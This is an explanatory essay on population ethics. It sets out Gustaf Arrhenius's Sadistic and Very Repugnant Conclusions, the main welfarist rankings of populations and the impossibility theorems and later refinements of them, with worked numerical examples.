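# Gustaf Arrhenius on the Sadistic Conclusion and the Very Repugnant Conclusion

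## Ranking populations of different sizes

Gustaf Arrhenius (born 1966) is a Swedish professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm University and has directed the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm since 2014. He works on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with how to judge outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. His best-known results in the field are impossibility theorems, which prove that no ranking of populations can meet all of a short list of reasonable-looking requirements. He also named two implications that philosophers now use as standard tests of such rankings. The Sadistic Conclusion is that it can be better to add people whose lives are bad for them than people whose lives are good for them, even when neither addition affects anyone else. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any population of excellent lives and any number of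 very bad lives, the very bad lives together with enough lives barely worth living make a better population than the excellent one.

Average utilitarianism implies the former and total utilitarianism implies the latter, which is a large part of why the subject is hard.

### Populations and welfare

A population axiology ranks possible populations as better, worse or equally good. A population is a finite set of lives, and the ranking concerns how good populations are in themselves, not what they might lead to. In *Future Generations*, his Uppsala dissertation, Arrhenius (2000) requires little of such a ranking. It must be transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), but it may leave some pairs unranked. He compares populations with other things equal, so that liberty, cultural diversity, desert and the like do not affect the ranking. Anyone who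 thinks that welfare counts for something when nothing else is at stake, utilitarian or not, therefore has to address these comparisons.

Welfare is how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. A life can be beautiful, dramatic or morally admirable and still go badly for that person. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a life go well (pleasure, satisfied desires, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship), and Arrhenius leaves the question open because his results do not depend on it. His results do require a zero point, however. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) defines a life as having neutral welfare if it has the same welfare as a life with no good or bad components. Lives above that level have positive welfare, or are "worth living", and lives below it have negative welfare. For a hedonist, who thinks pleasure is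 the only good and pain the only bad, a life without either is neutral. In a later chapter, *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) sets the zero point by comparison with a single neutral component, one that makes a life neither better nor worse. The change does not affect the examples below.

Arrhenius calls the value that a life adds to a population the life's contributive value. It is the value of the population with that life in it minus the value without it, and it is distinct from how good the life is for the person living it. The claim that the two must be equal is substantive, and most of the rival views in this field reject it.

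### Four formulas

Take a population of n people with welfare u₁, u₂, …, uₙ and average welfare Q.

- Total utilitarianism: u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, which is the same as n × Q.
- Average utilitarianism: (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n, which is Q.
- Critical-level utilitarianism: (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c), where c is a fixed positive level.
- Yew-Kwang Ng's variable value view: f(n) × Q, where f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ and k lies between 0 and 1.

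The total view is the only one on which a life always adds exactly its own welfare. On the critical-level view, developed by the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, adding a life worth living makes the population worse if its welfare is below the critical level c. Ng, also an economist, instead gives less weight to each increase in population size. The first person counts as 1, the second as k, the third as k², and so on, so the sum f(n) never reaches 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.9, the ceiling is 10. While the population is small, f(n) stays close to n and the view behaves like the total view. Once the population is large, f(n) hardly changes and only average welfare matters.

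### The Repugnant Conclusion

Derek Parfit posed the field's central problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The problem, in his original wording as quoted in Arrhenius's *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things equal, even though its members have "lives that are barely worth living". Parfit chose ten billion to keep the example close to the actual world, in which, he supposed, many people would think that sheer quantity of welfare had stopped mattering. Arrhenius drops the figure. In his version, for any perfectly equal population with very high welfare, there is a better population with very low positive welfare.

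Henry Sidgwick came close to the Repugnant Conclusion a century before Parfit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Repugnant Conclusion*, Sidgwick held that a utilitarian should want population to grow past the point at which average happiness is greatest. Unlike Parfit, he did not treat this as an objection.

For example, population A might have 10 people, each at welfare 100, and population Z might have 2,000 people, each at welfare 1.

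| View | Value of A | Value of Z | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 | Z |
| Average | 100 | 1 | A |
| Critical-level, c = 5 | 950 | −8,000 | A |
| Variable value, k = 0.9 | about 651 | about 10 | A |

The result doesn't depend on these particular figures. On the total view, a population of n people at a high level H is worse than a population at a low level L whenever the second has more than n × H / L members, which in this example is more than 1,000. The proof assumes that populations can be arbitrarily large. Arrhenius points this out in the dissertation and says that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally noticed it. He thinks the assumption is harmless because anyone who can imagine n people can imagine n + 1.

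Adding people to Z does not raise it above A on the other three views. Its average stays at 1, its critical-level value falls further, and its variable value stays under 10. If k is 0.999, however, the ceiling on variable value rises to 1,000. A's ten excellent lives then score about 995.5, while 6,000 lives at welfare 1 score about 997.5, so Z ranks higher. An eleventh excellent life raises A's score to about 1,095, more than any number of lives at welfare 1 can reach. Ng's view therefore blocks the Repugnant Conclusion when the excellent population is large enough, and how large it must be depends on k.

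Sidgwick associated the goal of the greatest average happiness with the political economists of Malthus's school, and the average view later became the most popular one among welfare economists. Philosophers adopted it because it clearly avoids Parfit's result. Ng designed his view, which he called theory X′, as a candidate for the "theory X" that Parfit had looked for and not found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the intuition behind it with the thought that Noah had a much stronger obligation to have children after the Flood than anyone has now. The critical-level view must set c above the level of a life barely worth living to avoid Parfit's result, but low enough that clearly good lives do not count as losses. It is not obvious that such a level exists.

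Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö, Richard Hare and Jesper Ryberg have each argued that even privileged lives may be only just worth living, in which case life in Z would be much like life in the comfortable parts of the present world, and not very repugnant. Arrhenius replies that, if they are right, the present world is worse than people thought, but nothing follows about how excellent lives compare with lives barely worth living, which is the comparison people object to. He has another reply to Tännsjö, who is a hedonist and a total utilitarian. Together, these views imply that a life consisting of one minute of slight happiness has positive welfare, and that for any population living as well as the privileged do now, there is a better one made up of such one-minute lives. This reply is stronger because it reaches a repugnant result even if Tännsjö's low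 estimate of privileged lives is correct.

### Mere addition

The Mere Addition Principle holds that adding people with positive welfare, without affecting anyone else, does not make a population worse. Suppose population A has 10 people at welfare 100, and A+ adds 10 people at 50. The principle implies that A+ is not worse than A. Population B has 20 people, all at 80. B has more total welfare than A+ (1,600 against 1,500), a higher average and perfect equality, so it is surely better than A+. If the ranking is transitive and leaves no pair unranked, B is also better than A. Repeating these two steps often enough produces a huge population of lives barely worth living that is better than A. This is Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, which reaches the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming the total view.

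The obvious response is to drop the principle, as all three rivals of the total view do. With the same c and k as in the table, adding ten people at welfare 1 to the original A lowers the average from 100 to 50.5, the critical-level value from 950 to 910 and the variable value from about 651 to about 444. Ng accepted this result, as did Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, and Parfit told Arrhenius that most people find it easy to believe that extra lives only just worth living would make things worse. Arrhenius does not insist on the principle either, but he found that views that drop it tend to imply the Sadistic Conclusion.

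### From intuitions to theorems

Moral philosophers commonly test theories against cases, and they count it as a reason to reject a theory if it implies something nearly everyone finds unacceptable after reflection. One worry about this practice is that the intuitions firm enough to rely on are truisms, which would rule out only the most implausible theories. Arrhenius's work suggests a more serious problem, which is that the truisms contradict each other.

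To make his argument exact, Arrhenius turns an intuition into an adequacy condition, a requirement that any acceptable population axiology is supposed to meet, and then weakens it until it is very hard to deny. In his dissertation, the dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion becomes the Quality Condition, which requires that at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare be at least as good as every population with very low positive welfare. A theory could meet this condition and still rank almost every excellent population below some large population with very low positive welfare. Arrhenius notes that most people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion believe something far stronger, but he does not need the stronger claim. A weaker condition excludes fewer theories, and a critic who rejects it to escape the theorem must also reject every stronger condition that implies it.

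Arrhenius also weakens the assumptions about measurement. Total welfare can be compared across populations of different sizes only if the zero point is fixed. One life at 10 and two lives at 5 have equal totals, but adding 10 to each life's figure changes the totals to 20 and 30. Some critics had suspected that the paradoxes come from summing or averaging welfare. The conditions in his dissertation do not require either operation, so this suspicion does not apply to its theorems.

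The last step is the proof that no axiology meets all the conditions in a given set, but this does not show which condition to give up. In the 2013 encyclopedia entry, Arrhenius lists three remaining options: abandoning one of the conditions, becoming a sceptic about at least this part of ethics, or explaining away the significance of the theorems.

The Very Repugnant Conclusion also came from weakening a condition. A few philosophers accept Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, so a theorem with a condition that forbids it does not trouble them. Arrhenius therefore replaced that condition with one that forbids only the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Someone might well reject this conclusion while accepting Parfit's, for instance because they give suffering more weight than happiness.

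Arrhenius uses the Sadistic Conclusion against the average view, Ng's view and the critical-level view, and the Very Repugnant Conclusion against the total view, which he had already rejected for implying Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. He does not treat the first as a case for the total view or the second as a case for a critical level. In *Précis Population Ethics*, a short summary for general readers, Arrhenius (2017) says that the theories which avoid the classical absurdities have implications "at least as absurd and counterintuitive". He does not conclude that there are no duties to future people, and writes there that nihilism is only one of many possible conclusions.

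### When the two names appeared

Arrhenius named both conclusions. The Sadistic Conclusion is usually dated to his October 2000 article in *Economics and Philosophy*, which introduces it as "what I call the Sadistic Conclusion", but the idea was in circulation by 1998 at the latest. The same phrase appears in his Uppsala dissertation, dated April 2000. The dissertation quotes a 1998 paper by the Swedish philosopher Erik Carlson, who refers to the conclusion by its initials and doubts that it is so bad. It also credits Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson with pointing out in 1997 that a modified critical-level view avoids the conclusion. Arrhenius had presented versions of the article at conferences from 1995 on, and had defended an earlier version of part of the dissertation at the University of Toronto, where his thesis was *Population Axiology* (2000).

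The Very Repugnant Conclusion came later, and Arrhenius traces it to a 2003 paper of that title in a volume of essays from Uppsala University. The criticism of the total view in his Uppsala dissertation goes no further than the Repugnant Conclusion. He does use a related idea there, in an example against another variable value view, Theodore Sider's. In a world already full of hellish lives, Sider's formula favours adding many more of them provided that one life of low positive welfare is added too. The Weak Quality Addition Condition also changed between 2000 and 2011. The 2000 version compares adding excellent lives with adding lives barely worth living, and in the 2011 version the second group also includes people who suffer terribly.

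Arrhenius's book *Population Ethics: The Challenge of Future Generations*, which would bring all this together, has long been forthcoming. He cited it as a 2012 title from Oxford University Press, the Academia Europaea page *Gustaf Arrhenius* lists it as forthcoming in 2014, and in the 2017 summary he calls it "my book". There is no sign of a published edition as of December 2026. *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, which he edited with three colleagues, is a different work. Readers who want the proofs still go to the dissertation, the 2000 article and the 2011 chapter.

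## The Sadistic Conclusion: adding bad lives rather than good ones

Views that drop the Mere Addition Principle allow lives worth living to make a population worse, sometimes by more than lives with negative welfare would. This leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, which Arrhenius defines exactly in the 2000 article. It holds that there are populations A, B and C such that:

- everyone in A has positive welfare;
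- everyone in B has negative welfare;
- B ∪ C is better than A ∪ C.

C is the background population, the people who exist with the same welfare either way, and it may be empty. A and B must each have at least one member and can differ in size. In practice A has to be the larger group, because on any sensible view adding the good lives is better when the numbers are equal.

A view implies the Sadistic Conclusion if, on that view, adding bad lives is better than adding good ones in at least one case, even if the only bad life in that case is very slightly bad. The Repugnant Conclusion, by contrast, covers every excellent population.

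The definition only compares two additions, so it does not imply that adding bad lives is good. In each example below, both additions are worse than adding nobody.

### Three derivations

| View | Before | After adding bad lives | After adding good lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | ten people at 100: 100 | one at −10: 90 | ten at 50: 75 |
| Ng, k = 0.9 | one person at 100: 100 | one at −1: about 94 | two at 1: about 92 |
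| Critical-level, c = 10 | any population | one at −10: 20 lower | thirty at 9: 30 lower |

On the average view, how much worse the added people make the outcome depends on how far they fall below the average and on their number. One person at −10 is further below an average of 100 than a person at 50 is, but adding ten people at 50 lowers the average more.

The example for Ng's view comes from Arrhenius. Adding the bad life gives two people with an average of 49.5, and f(2) is 1.9, so the score is 94.05. Adding the two good lives gives an average of 34, and f(3) is 2.71, so the score is 92.14. Changing k does not avoid the problem, since Ng's view behaves like the average view once the population is large.

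The critical-level view implies the same ranking regardless of who else exists. If the critical level is 10, one life at −10 falls 20 below it, while thirty lives at 9 each fall 1 below it, for a total of 30, so adding the thirty lives is worse.

The average view and Ng's view also imply that adding a bad life can make a population better, which is worse than the Sadistic Conclusion and easy to confuse with it. If ten people live at −100, adding an eleventh at −10 raises the average to about −92, so the extra life is an improvement on both views. Parfit had rejected the average view because of a similar case, in which tyrants promise to make people's children suffer slightly less than their parents. The critical-level view avoids this problem because it implies that every added bad life makes a population worse.

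### The Strong Sadistic Conclusion

The critical-level view has its own problem, which Arrhenius calls the Strong Sadistic Conclusion (the Very Sadistic Conclusion in his dissertation). For any population in which everyone has negative welfare, there is a worse one in which everyone has positive welfare. With a critical level of 10, a thousand people at −100 score −110,000, while 110,001 people at 9, with lives worth living, score −110,001. However terrible the first population is, a large enough population just below the critical level will score lower.

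The average view and Ng's view avoid this, because the average is always positive in a population of good lives and negative in a population of bad ones. They imply sadistic conclusions only when the added people would lower the average of an existing population.

Critical-level views also give the wrong result when every life is good. With a critical level of 10, ten people at 5 score −50 and twenty people at 7 score −60. The second population therefore ranks as worse, even though it is larger and perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than anyone in the first.

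### The theorem of 2000

The impossibility theorem in the 2000 article does not assume the Mere Addition Principle. It concerns views that rank all populations by welfare alone, and it uses three principles:

- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
- **Addition.** If it is bad to add some people who are all worse off than the original people, it is at least as bad to add a greater number who are worse off still.
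- **Minimal Non-Extreme Priority.** There is some number n such that adding n people with very high welfare and one person with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.

Arrhenius proves that any view meeting all three implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion or the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. The Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size that has lower average welfare, and therefore lower total welfare.

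The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and the average view, Ng's view and the critical-level view imply the Sadistic Conclusion. Sider's view, which keeps the Mere Addition Principle, implies the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. It orders the good lives from best to worst, counts the best in full, and multiplies the next by k, the one after that by k², and so on. With k = 0.9, two people at 50 score 50 + 45 = 95, but one at 60 and one at 39 score 60 + 35.1 = 95.1, so the less equal population ranks higher despite its lower total welfare. For this reason, Sider did not endorse the formula. Maximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off member, avoids all three conclusions, but it violates Minimal Non-Extreme Priority because a single slightly bad life outweighs any number of excellent ones.

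### Leaving some populations unranked

The proof assumes that, of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. Without that assumption, the proof fails at its first step, because someone can hold that no large population of barely good lives is better than an excellent one, but that some are not worse either.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proposed a view of this kind. It uses a range of critical levels, and one population is better than another of a different size only if it scores higher at every level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 10, for example, the view does not rank adding thirty people at 9 against adding one person at −10. At a critical level of 0 the good lives score higher (270 against −10), but at 10 the bad life does (−20 against −30). The view therefore avoids the Sadistic Conclusion.

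Arrhenius objects in the dissertation that the range view leaves the wrong populations unranked. On this view, a thousand people at −100 are not worse than 110,001 people at 9. Most people think they are clearly worse, so leaving the two unranked is a mistake. He therefore states his Non-Sadism Condition positively, as the requirement that adding any number of good lives be at least as good as adding any number of bad ones. The range view avoids the Sadistic Conclusion but fails this condition.

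In the 2000 article, Arrhenius replies more generally that a view concerned only with welfare needs a welfare-based reason for leaving populations unranked. The obvious reason is that different people's welfare cannot be compared. But that would leave far too many populations unranked, and it leads to impossibility theorems like Kenneth Arrow's, which arise even when the population is fixed. Adding other values, such as liberty, does not help, because the populations being compared can be equal in those respects. Arrhenius does not claim to have settled the matter, and he grants that the idea of leaving some populations unranked deserves more attention. His later theorems do not assume that every pair of populations is ranked, so they also apply to views that leave some pairs unranked.

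### How bad do the bad lives have to be?

The proof of the 2000 theorem uses the ban on the Sadistic Conclusion only once. It considers a group of people with excellent lives and compares adding one person with slightly negative welfare to adding a very large number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The ban requires the larger addition to be at least as good.

Carlson (1998), in *Mere Addition and Two Trilemmas of Population Ethics*, had already suggested that adding the single bad life might be better in a case like this. With that addition, almost everyone has a very high quality of life and nobody is very unhappy. With the large addition, the vast majority have lives barely worth living. Arrhenius suspects that this argument persuades people only because they mistakenly take a life "barely worth living" to be bad for the person living it. That may explain some of its appeal,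 but Carlson is comparing the two populations as wholes, and someone can share his judgement without making that mistake. Arrhenius concedes that intuitions as general as Non-Sadism may deserve some suspicion.

He therefore relies on a weaker test, Weak Non-Sadism, which appears in the dissertation and again in his 2011 theorem. As Arrhenius defines it there, the test requires that there be some number of lives at some negative welfare level such that adding any number of people with positive welfare, to any background population, is at least as good as adding those bad lives. A view can pass this test and still agree with Carlson about one slightly bad life. It fails only if no number of lives at any negative welfare level meets this condition.

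All three views fail. The earlier comparison between a thousand people at −100 and 110,001 people at 9 shows this for the critical-level view, since a similar comparison can be made for any number of bad lives at any level. On the average view, if a million people already exist at 100, adding a thousand people at −100 lowers the average to about 99.8, while adding a million people at 90 lowers it to 95. A fixed group of bad lives makes less difference to the average as the background population grows, and the number of good lives added can always be larger. Ng's view gives the same result once f(n) is close to its ceiling. Carlson's defence doesn't cover these cases, because it relied on there being no great unhappiness.

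A bolder response is to accept the Sadistic Conclusion and deny that it has much content. Suppose it would be bad to create a large underclass whose lives are limited and miserable but still just worth living. Bad outcomes come in degrees, so some other bad outcome must be a little less bad, and creating one person with a life just below neutral could be such an outcome. On this account the name is unfair, because people who accept the conclusion don't have to be glad that the person suffers and would improve that life if they could.

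The underclass example is flawed because belonging to an underclass is bad in itself, and an underclass can make life worse for everyone else. The Sadistic Conclusion holds the original people's welfare fixed and counts every harm to the newcomers in their own welfare. A better test would place the less fortunate people on a distant planet, where neither group ever hears of the other. It is much less clear that their existence would then be bad. The argument also assumes that the badness of adding such people keeps growing with their number, which someone could deny.

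### The link with mere addition

Franz and Spears (2020), in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*, show how much follows from that assumption. They consider rankings that are transitive and cover every pair of populations, and they add three requirements:

- **Same-number Pareto.** If nobody is worse off and someone is better off, a population of the same size is better.
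- **Continuity.** A sufficiently small change in welfare does not overturn a strict preference.
- **Consistent Expansion.** If adding some number of people at a given level makes a population worse, adding some greater number at that level makes it worse still.

Given these assumptions, any view that violates the Mere Addition Principle implies the Sadistic Conclusion. If adding one person with positive welfare makes a population worse, then by Pareto, adding a neutral life instead makes it even worse. By Consistent Expansion, adding some larger number of neutral lives is worse than adding one. If we lower the single neutral life slightly below zero and raise the others slightly above it, the ranking stays the same by continuity, so adding the one bad life is better than adding the many good ones. On the average view, for example, if one person is at 100, adding one neutral life gives an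 average of 50 and adding nine gives 10. If the one added life is instead at −1 and the nine are at 1, the average is 49.5 with the bad life and 10.9 with the nine good ones.

The converse needs the assumption that adding bad lives never makes a population better. Adding good lives is then at least as good as adding nobody, which is at least as good as adding bad lives. The average view violates both this assumption and the Mere Addition Principle, so it is not a counterexample to the equivalence. Maximin is an exception to the first half of the result. It violates the Mere Addition Principle without implying the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding more people at the lowest level makes no further difference. Franz and Spears argue that no view defended in the economics literature is an exception, and that the result may strengthen the case for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Bossert instead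 accepts the Sadistic Conclusion, arguing that a critical-level utilitarian finds neither addition attractive.

The equivalence also makes the Sadistic Conclusion less useful as a separate objection. Non-Sadism seems obvious largely because adding good lives seems harmless. If adding good lives can be bad, there is no obvious reason why it must always be less bad than adding bad ones.

Weak Non-Sadism is open to the same doubt. Let B be a population as terrible as Weak Non-Sadism requires, and let A be a population with trillions of excellent lives for every life in B. Someone who escapes the Mere Addition Paradox by rejecting mere addition must say that adding enough barely good lives to A makes it worse than Z, a population in which every life is barely worth living. But A together with B, in which almost everyone has an excellent life, is plausibly no worse than Z. So adding the barely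 good lives to A is worse than adding B, which violates Weak Non-Sadism.

This is a good reply on behalf of the average view and Ng's view, whose sadistic verdicts all depend on a background population. It does much less for the critical-level view. The Strong Sadistic Conclusion ranks a population of people in agony above a population of people whose lives are worth living, with no background population that the good lives could make worse, so a person can reject mere addition and still find that ranking absurd.

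### Avoiding both conclusions

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, prove that the conflict between the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions does not depend on Ng's formula. They consider every view that scores a perfectly equal population by its welfare above some reference level, multiplied by a function of population size that never decreases as the population grows. They also require that a fixed group of people matter less and less as the number of other people, all at the same welfare level, grows. Any such view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic one. The result covers views that Arrhenius's theorem does not, such as one based on median welfare. Sider's view and some versions of maximin avoid both conclusions by violating the second requirement.

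Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, finds rankings that avoid both and still satisfy Pareto, treat everyone alike and never count a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person as a loss. He begins with an impossibility result, which includes continuity and one less familiar requirement. For any population of good lives, some increase in those people's welfare must be enough to make up for adding one neutral life. His first ranking drops this requirement. In a simple version, its score is

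f(total welfare) + geometric mean of welfare,

where f rises with the total but never passes a ceiling. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n people's welfare levels, and it counts as zero if anyone is at or below neutral.

Suppose that f is 0 at a total of 0 and has a ceiling of 10. A population at 1 then scores at most 11, however large it is, while a population at 100 scores more than 100, so the ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Adding a bad life is always worse than adding good lives, because it lowers the total and sets the geometric mean to zero. The ranking still violates the Mere Addition Principle, since adding a person at 1 to a person at 100 cuts the geometric mean from 100 to 10. Franz and Spears's result does not apply to the ranking because it violates Consistent Expansion: one neutral life sets the geometric mean to zero, and further neutral lives change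 nothing. The ranking also violates Arrhenius's Minimal Non-Extreme Priority when the background contains enough excellent lives, because one slightly bad life then lowers the score by more than any number of added excellent lives can raise it.

On this ranking, adding one person with a neutral life to what Sakamoto calls a "galactic utopia", with trillions of happy people, lowers its score to 10 at most. That is less than the score of a single person living alone at welfare level 11. His other ranking keeps the requirement about neutral lives and gives up continuity. It compares the bad lives first and uses the good ones only to break ties, so one slightly bad life outweighs any improvement for everyone else. Sakamoto himself calls these results unacceptable.

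He then strengthens both tests. The stronger test against repugnance rules out any welfare level at which a large enough population would be better than any given population, however well off. Critical-level views fail this test at levels just above the critical level. If c = 10, ten people at 100 score 900, but 901 people at 11 score 901. The stronger test against sadism requires that if one population is better than another on its own, adding it is also better than adding the other, whatever the existing population. In its strict form, this means that the existing population never affects a comparison.

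No ranking passes both of these tests if it also favours equality, prefers higher welfare in equal populations of the same size, and allows that adding a person at some welfare level c leaves at least one population exactly as good as before. Since the background population doesn't matter, adding people at c must then be neutral for every population. If we add an enormous number of people at c to any population and share the welfare equally, everyone ends up only slightly above c, and the result is at least as good as the original. This is the Mere Addition Paradox at level c instead of zero. Choosing a high c makes the outcome less repugnant, but a single life at c is then better than any number of lives slightly below it.

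The stronger test against sadism is demanding, though. Defenders of the average view and of Ng's view deliberately deny that the background is irrelevant, so they have little reason to accept the test. Sakamoto concludes that the serious candidates either treat the background as irrelevant and imply the weaker form of repugnance, or make the value of an added life depend on who else exists.

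## The Very Repugnant Conclusion: suffering outweighed by lives barely worth living

The total view never implies the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding good lives always raises total welfare and adding bad lives always lowers it. But it implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion: however many terrible lives a population contains, adding enough lives barely worth living would make it better than any given population of excellent lives. This follows because enough slightly good lives can outweigh any number of terrible ones. The Repugnant Conclusion is the same claim without the terrible lives.

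For example, a million people at 100 have a total welfare of 100 million, and a billion people at −100 have a total of −100 billion. If we add more than 100.1 billion people at 1 to the billion who suffer, the combined total exceeds 100 million, so the total view ranks that population above the million excellent lives. The first 100 billion added people offset the suffering, and just over 100 million more raise the total above that of the excellent lives. If the suffering were ten times as bad, just over 1,000.1 billion people at 1 would be enough.

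Anyone who accepts the Very Repugnant Conclusion should also accept Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, since raising the terrible lives to the level of the others would only improve the population. The reverse is less clear because, as Arrhenius notes, someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion by giving suffering more weight than happiness.

Multiplying suffering by a fixed weight does not avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A weight of 1,000, for example, only raises the number of people needed at 1 to just over 100 trillion. A ranking can avoid the conclusion by comparing the suffering in lives below −50 first and using total welfare only to break ties. It still places a large enough population at 1 above a million people at 100, since neither contains a life below −50, but no number of people at 1 can make up for a single person at −100.

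### The theorem of 2003

In his 2003 paper, Arrhenius proves that the total view is not alone, because every ranking that meets four conditions implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Teruji Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (2016), gives a much shorter version of the proof. He numbers welfare levels with integers, so that a neutral life is at 0 and lives barely worth living are at 1, 2 or 3. Neighbouring levels differ only slightly, by about as much welfare as a person gets from eating a gram of chocolate. The conditions are:

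- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two perfectly equal populations are the same size, the one with higher welfare is better.
- **Dominance Addition.** If everyone in a population becomes better off and some people with positive welfare join them, the result is at least as good.
- **General Non-Elitism.** If one person drops by one level, and enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level, the result is at least as good.
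- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** If one person drops by one level, however badly off that person already is, and enough people rise from lives barely worth living to excellent lives, the result is at least as good.

General Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority each concern one person dropping one level, but applying them repeatedly gives much larger trade-offs. Lowering someone from level 1 to level −100 takes 101 drops. Some finite number of people rising to excellent lives can make up for each drop, so a finite number can make up for all 101. The same is true if a million people drop that far.

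General Non-Elitism requires far more people, because those who gain at one step have to drop at the next. Even if one gain offset each loss, the group would double at each step, and lowering one person by 99 levels would take 2⁹⁹ people, or about 6 × 10²⁹. The proof requires only that this number be finite.

The table starts with ten excellent lives and ends with one terrible life among 556 people at 3. The numbers are large enough for the total view. A view that gives more weight to the worse off would need larger numbers, but the steps would be the same.

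| Population | Why it is at least as good as the one above | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| ten at 100 | (start) | 1,000 |
| ten at 101 | Egalitarian Dominance | 1,010 |
| ten at 102, 547 at 1 | Dominance Addition | 1,567 |
| eleven at 102, 545 at 1, one at −100 | General Non-Extreme Priority | 1,567 |
| 556 at 3, one at −100 | General Non-Elitism | 1,568 |

Everyone in the excellent population gains slightly, which makes the population strictly better. They gain slightly again, and 547 people with lives barely worth living join them. One newcomer then drops to −100 while another rises to 102. Finally, the eleven people at 102 drop to 3, and the 545 people at 1 rise to 3. The same chain works for any number of excellent lives and any amount of suffering.

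The obvious premise to reject is Dominance Addition. When the 547 people arrive, average welfare falls from 101 to about 2.8, so their arrival is a loss on the average view, despite the gains to the original ten. With a critical level of 10, the score falls from 910 to −4,003. Arrhenius calls Dominance Addition a controversial version of the Mere Addition Principle, and he set out to replace it.

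### Where the two tests meet

Arrhenius published the new theorem in 2009 and revised it in the 2011 chapter. It keeps Egalitarian Dominance, General Non-Extreme Priority and a slightly weaker form of General Non-Elitism, but replaces Dominance Addition with Weak Non-Sadism. Weak Non-Sadism requires that, for some number of lives at some negative welfare level, adding any number of lives with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those negative lives.

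The fifth condition, Weak Quality Addition, rules out a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It requires that, for any background population, there is some excellent population and some number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living. This condition is slightly stronger than ruling out the Very Repugnant Conclusion itself, which has no background population. The total view violates Weak Quality Addition, while the average view, Ng's view and the critical-level view violate Weak Non-Sadism.

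Thomas found a mistake in the proof. Under Weak Quality Addition, for each background population, some amount of suffering is too much for barely good lives to offset, and this amount can depend on the background. The proof picks such an amount and adds excellent lives to the background to compensate for it, but then applies the condition as if the background hadn't changed. With the larger background, the amount may be greater, which would require more excellent lives, and so on.

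Thomas can prove only a slightly weaker claim. For any amount of suffering, there is a background population to which it is better to add that suffering and enough lives barely worth living than to add any given number of excellent lives. Arrhenius had claimed that a single background population would work for every amount of suffering. Thomas considers his version not much less repugnant, though he admits that the difference is hard to understand. Ruling out his version would require a stronger condition than Weak Quality Addition, one under which some fixed amount of suffering is too much whatever the background population.

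The philosopher Tomi Francis repairs the theorem differently in *Repugnance without Mere Addition*. PhilPeople lists the paper as forthcoming in *Economics and Philosophy*, and RePEc lists it just above the journal's July 2026 issue. Francis strengthens General Non-Extreme Priority a little, so that the people who gain may already be well off. He can then derive the Very Repugnant Conclusion itself, with no background population:

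1. Take a large excellent population. Give a fixed number of its members terrible lives and make everyone else slightly better off. If enough people gain, the result is better.
2. Replace the terrible lives with an enormous number of lives barely worth living. By Weak Non-Sadism, this does not make things worse.
3. Lower the excellent lives until they are barely worth living, and raise the newcomers slightly to the same level. If there are enough newcomers, the result is better.
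4. Give a fixed number of people terrible lives again and make everyone else slightly better off. This is better for the same reason as in step 1.

The population at the end has only terrible lives and lives barely worth living, yet it ranks above the excellent population. Anyone who accepts Weak Non-Sadism and these trade-offs therefore gains little from the mistake in Arrhenius's proof.

### Welfare without small steps

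All of these proofs assume that a finite number of small steps can bridge any difference in welfare. Carlson (2015) argues in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* that this may be false. In his simplest example, a life's welfare is a pair of numbers, one for superior welfare and one for inferior welfare. The life with more superior welfare is better, and inferior welfare matters only when two lives have equal superior welfare. An excellent life might be (5, 0), a terrible life (−5, 0), and a life barely worth living (0, 1). A difference is slight only if both lives have the same amount of superior welfare, so no number of slight improvements leads from (0, 1) to (5, 0).

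Carlson ranks populations by adding up each kind of welfare and comparing the totals of superior welfare first. A million excellent lives score (5 million, 0), while a billion terrible lives and N lives barely worth living score (−5 billion, N), which is lower however large N is. This ranking meets all five conditions of the 2011 theorem and all four of the 2003 theorem. It easily meets General Non-Extreme Priority, because a slight loss never reduces superior welfare and raising even one person to an excellent life increases it.

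Derek Parfit and James Griffin both defended the idea that no amount of some goods can match the value of others. Parfit thought that a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an endless life of muzak and potatoes, even though every day of the endless life would have the same positive value. Griffin thought that fifty years at a very high level of well-being could outrank any number of years barely worth living.

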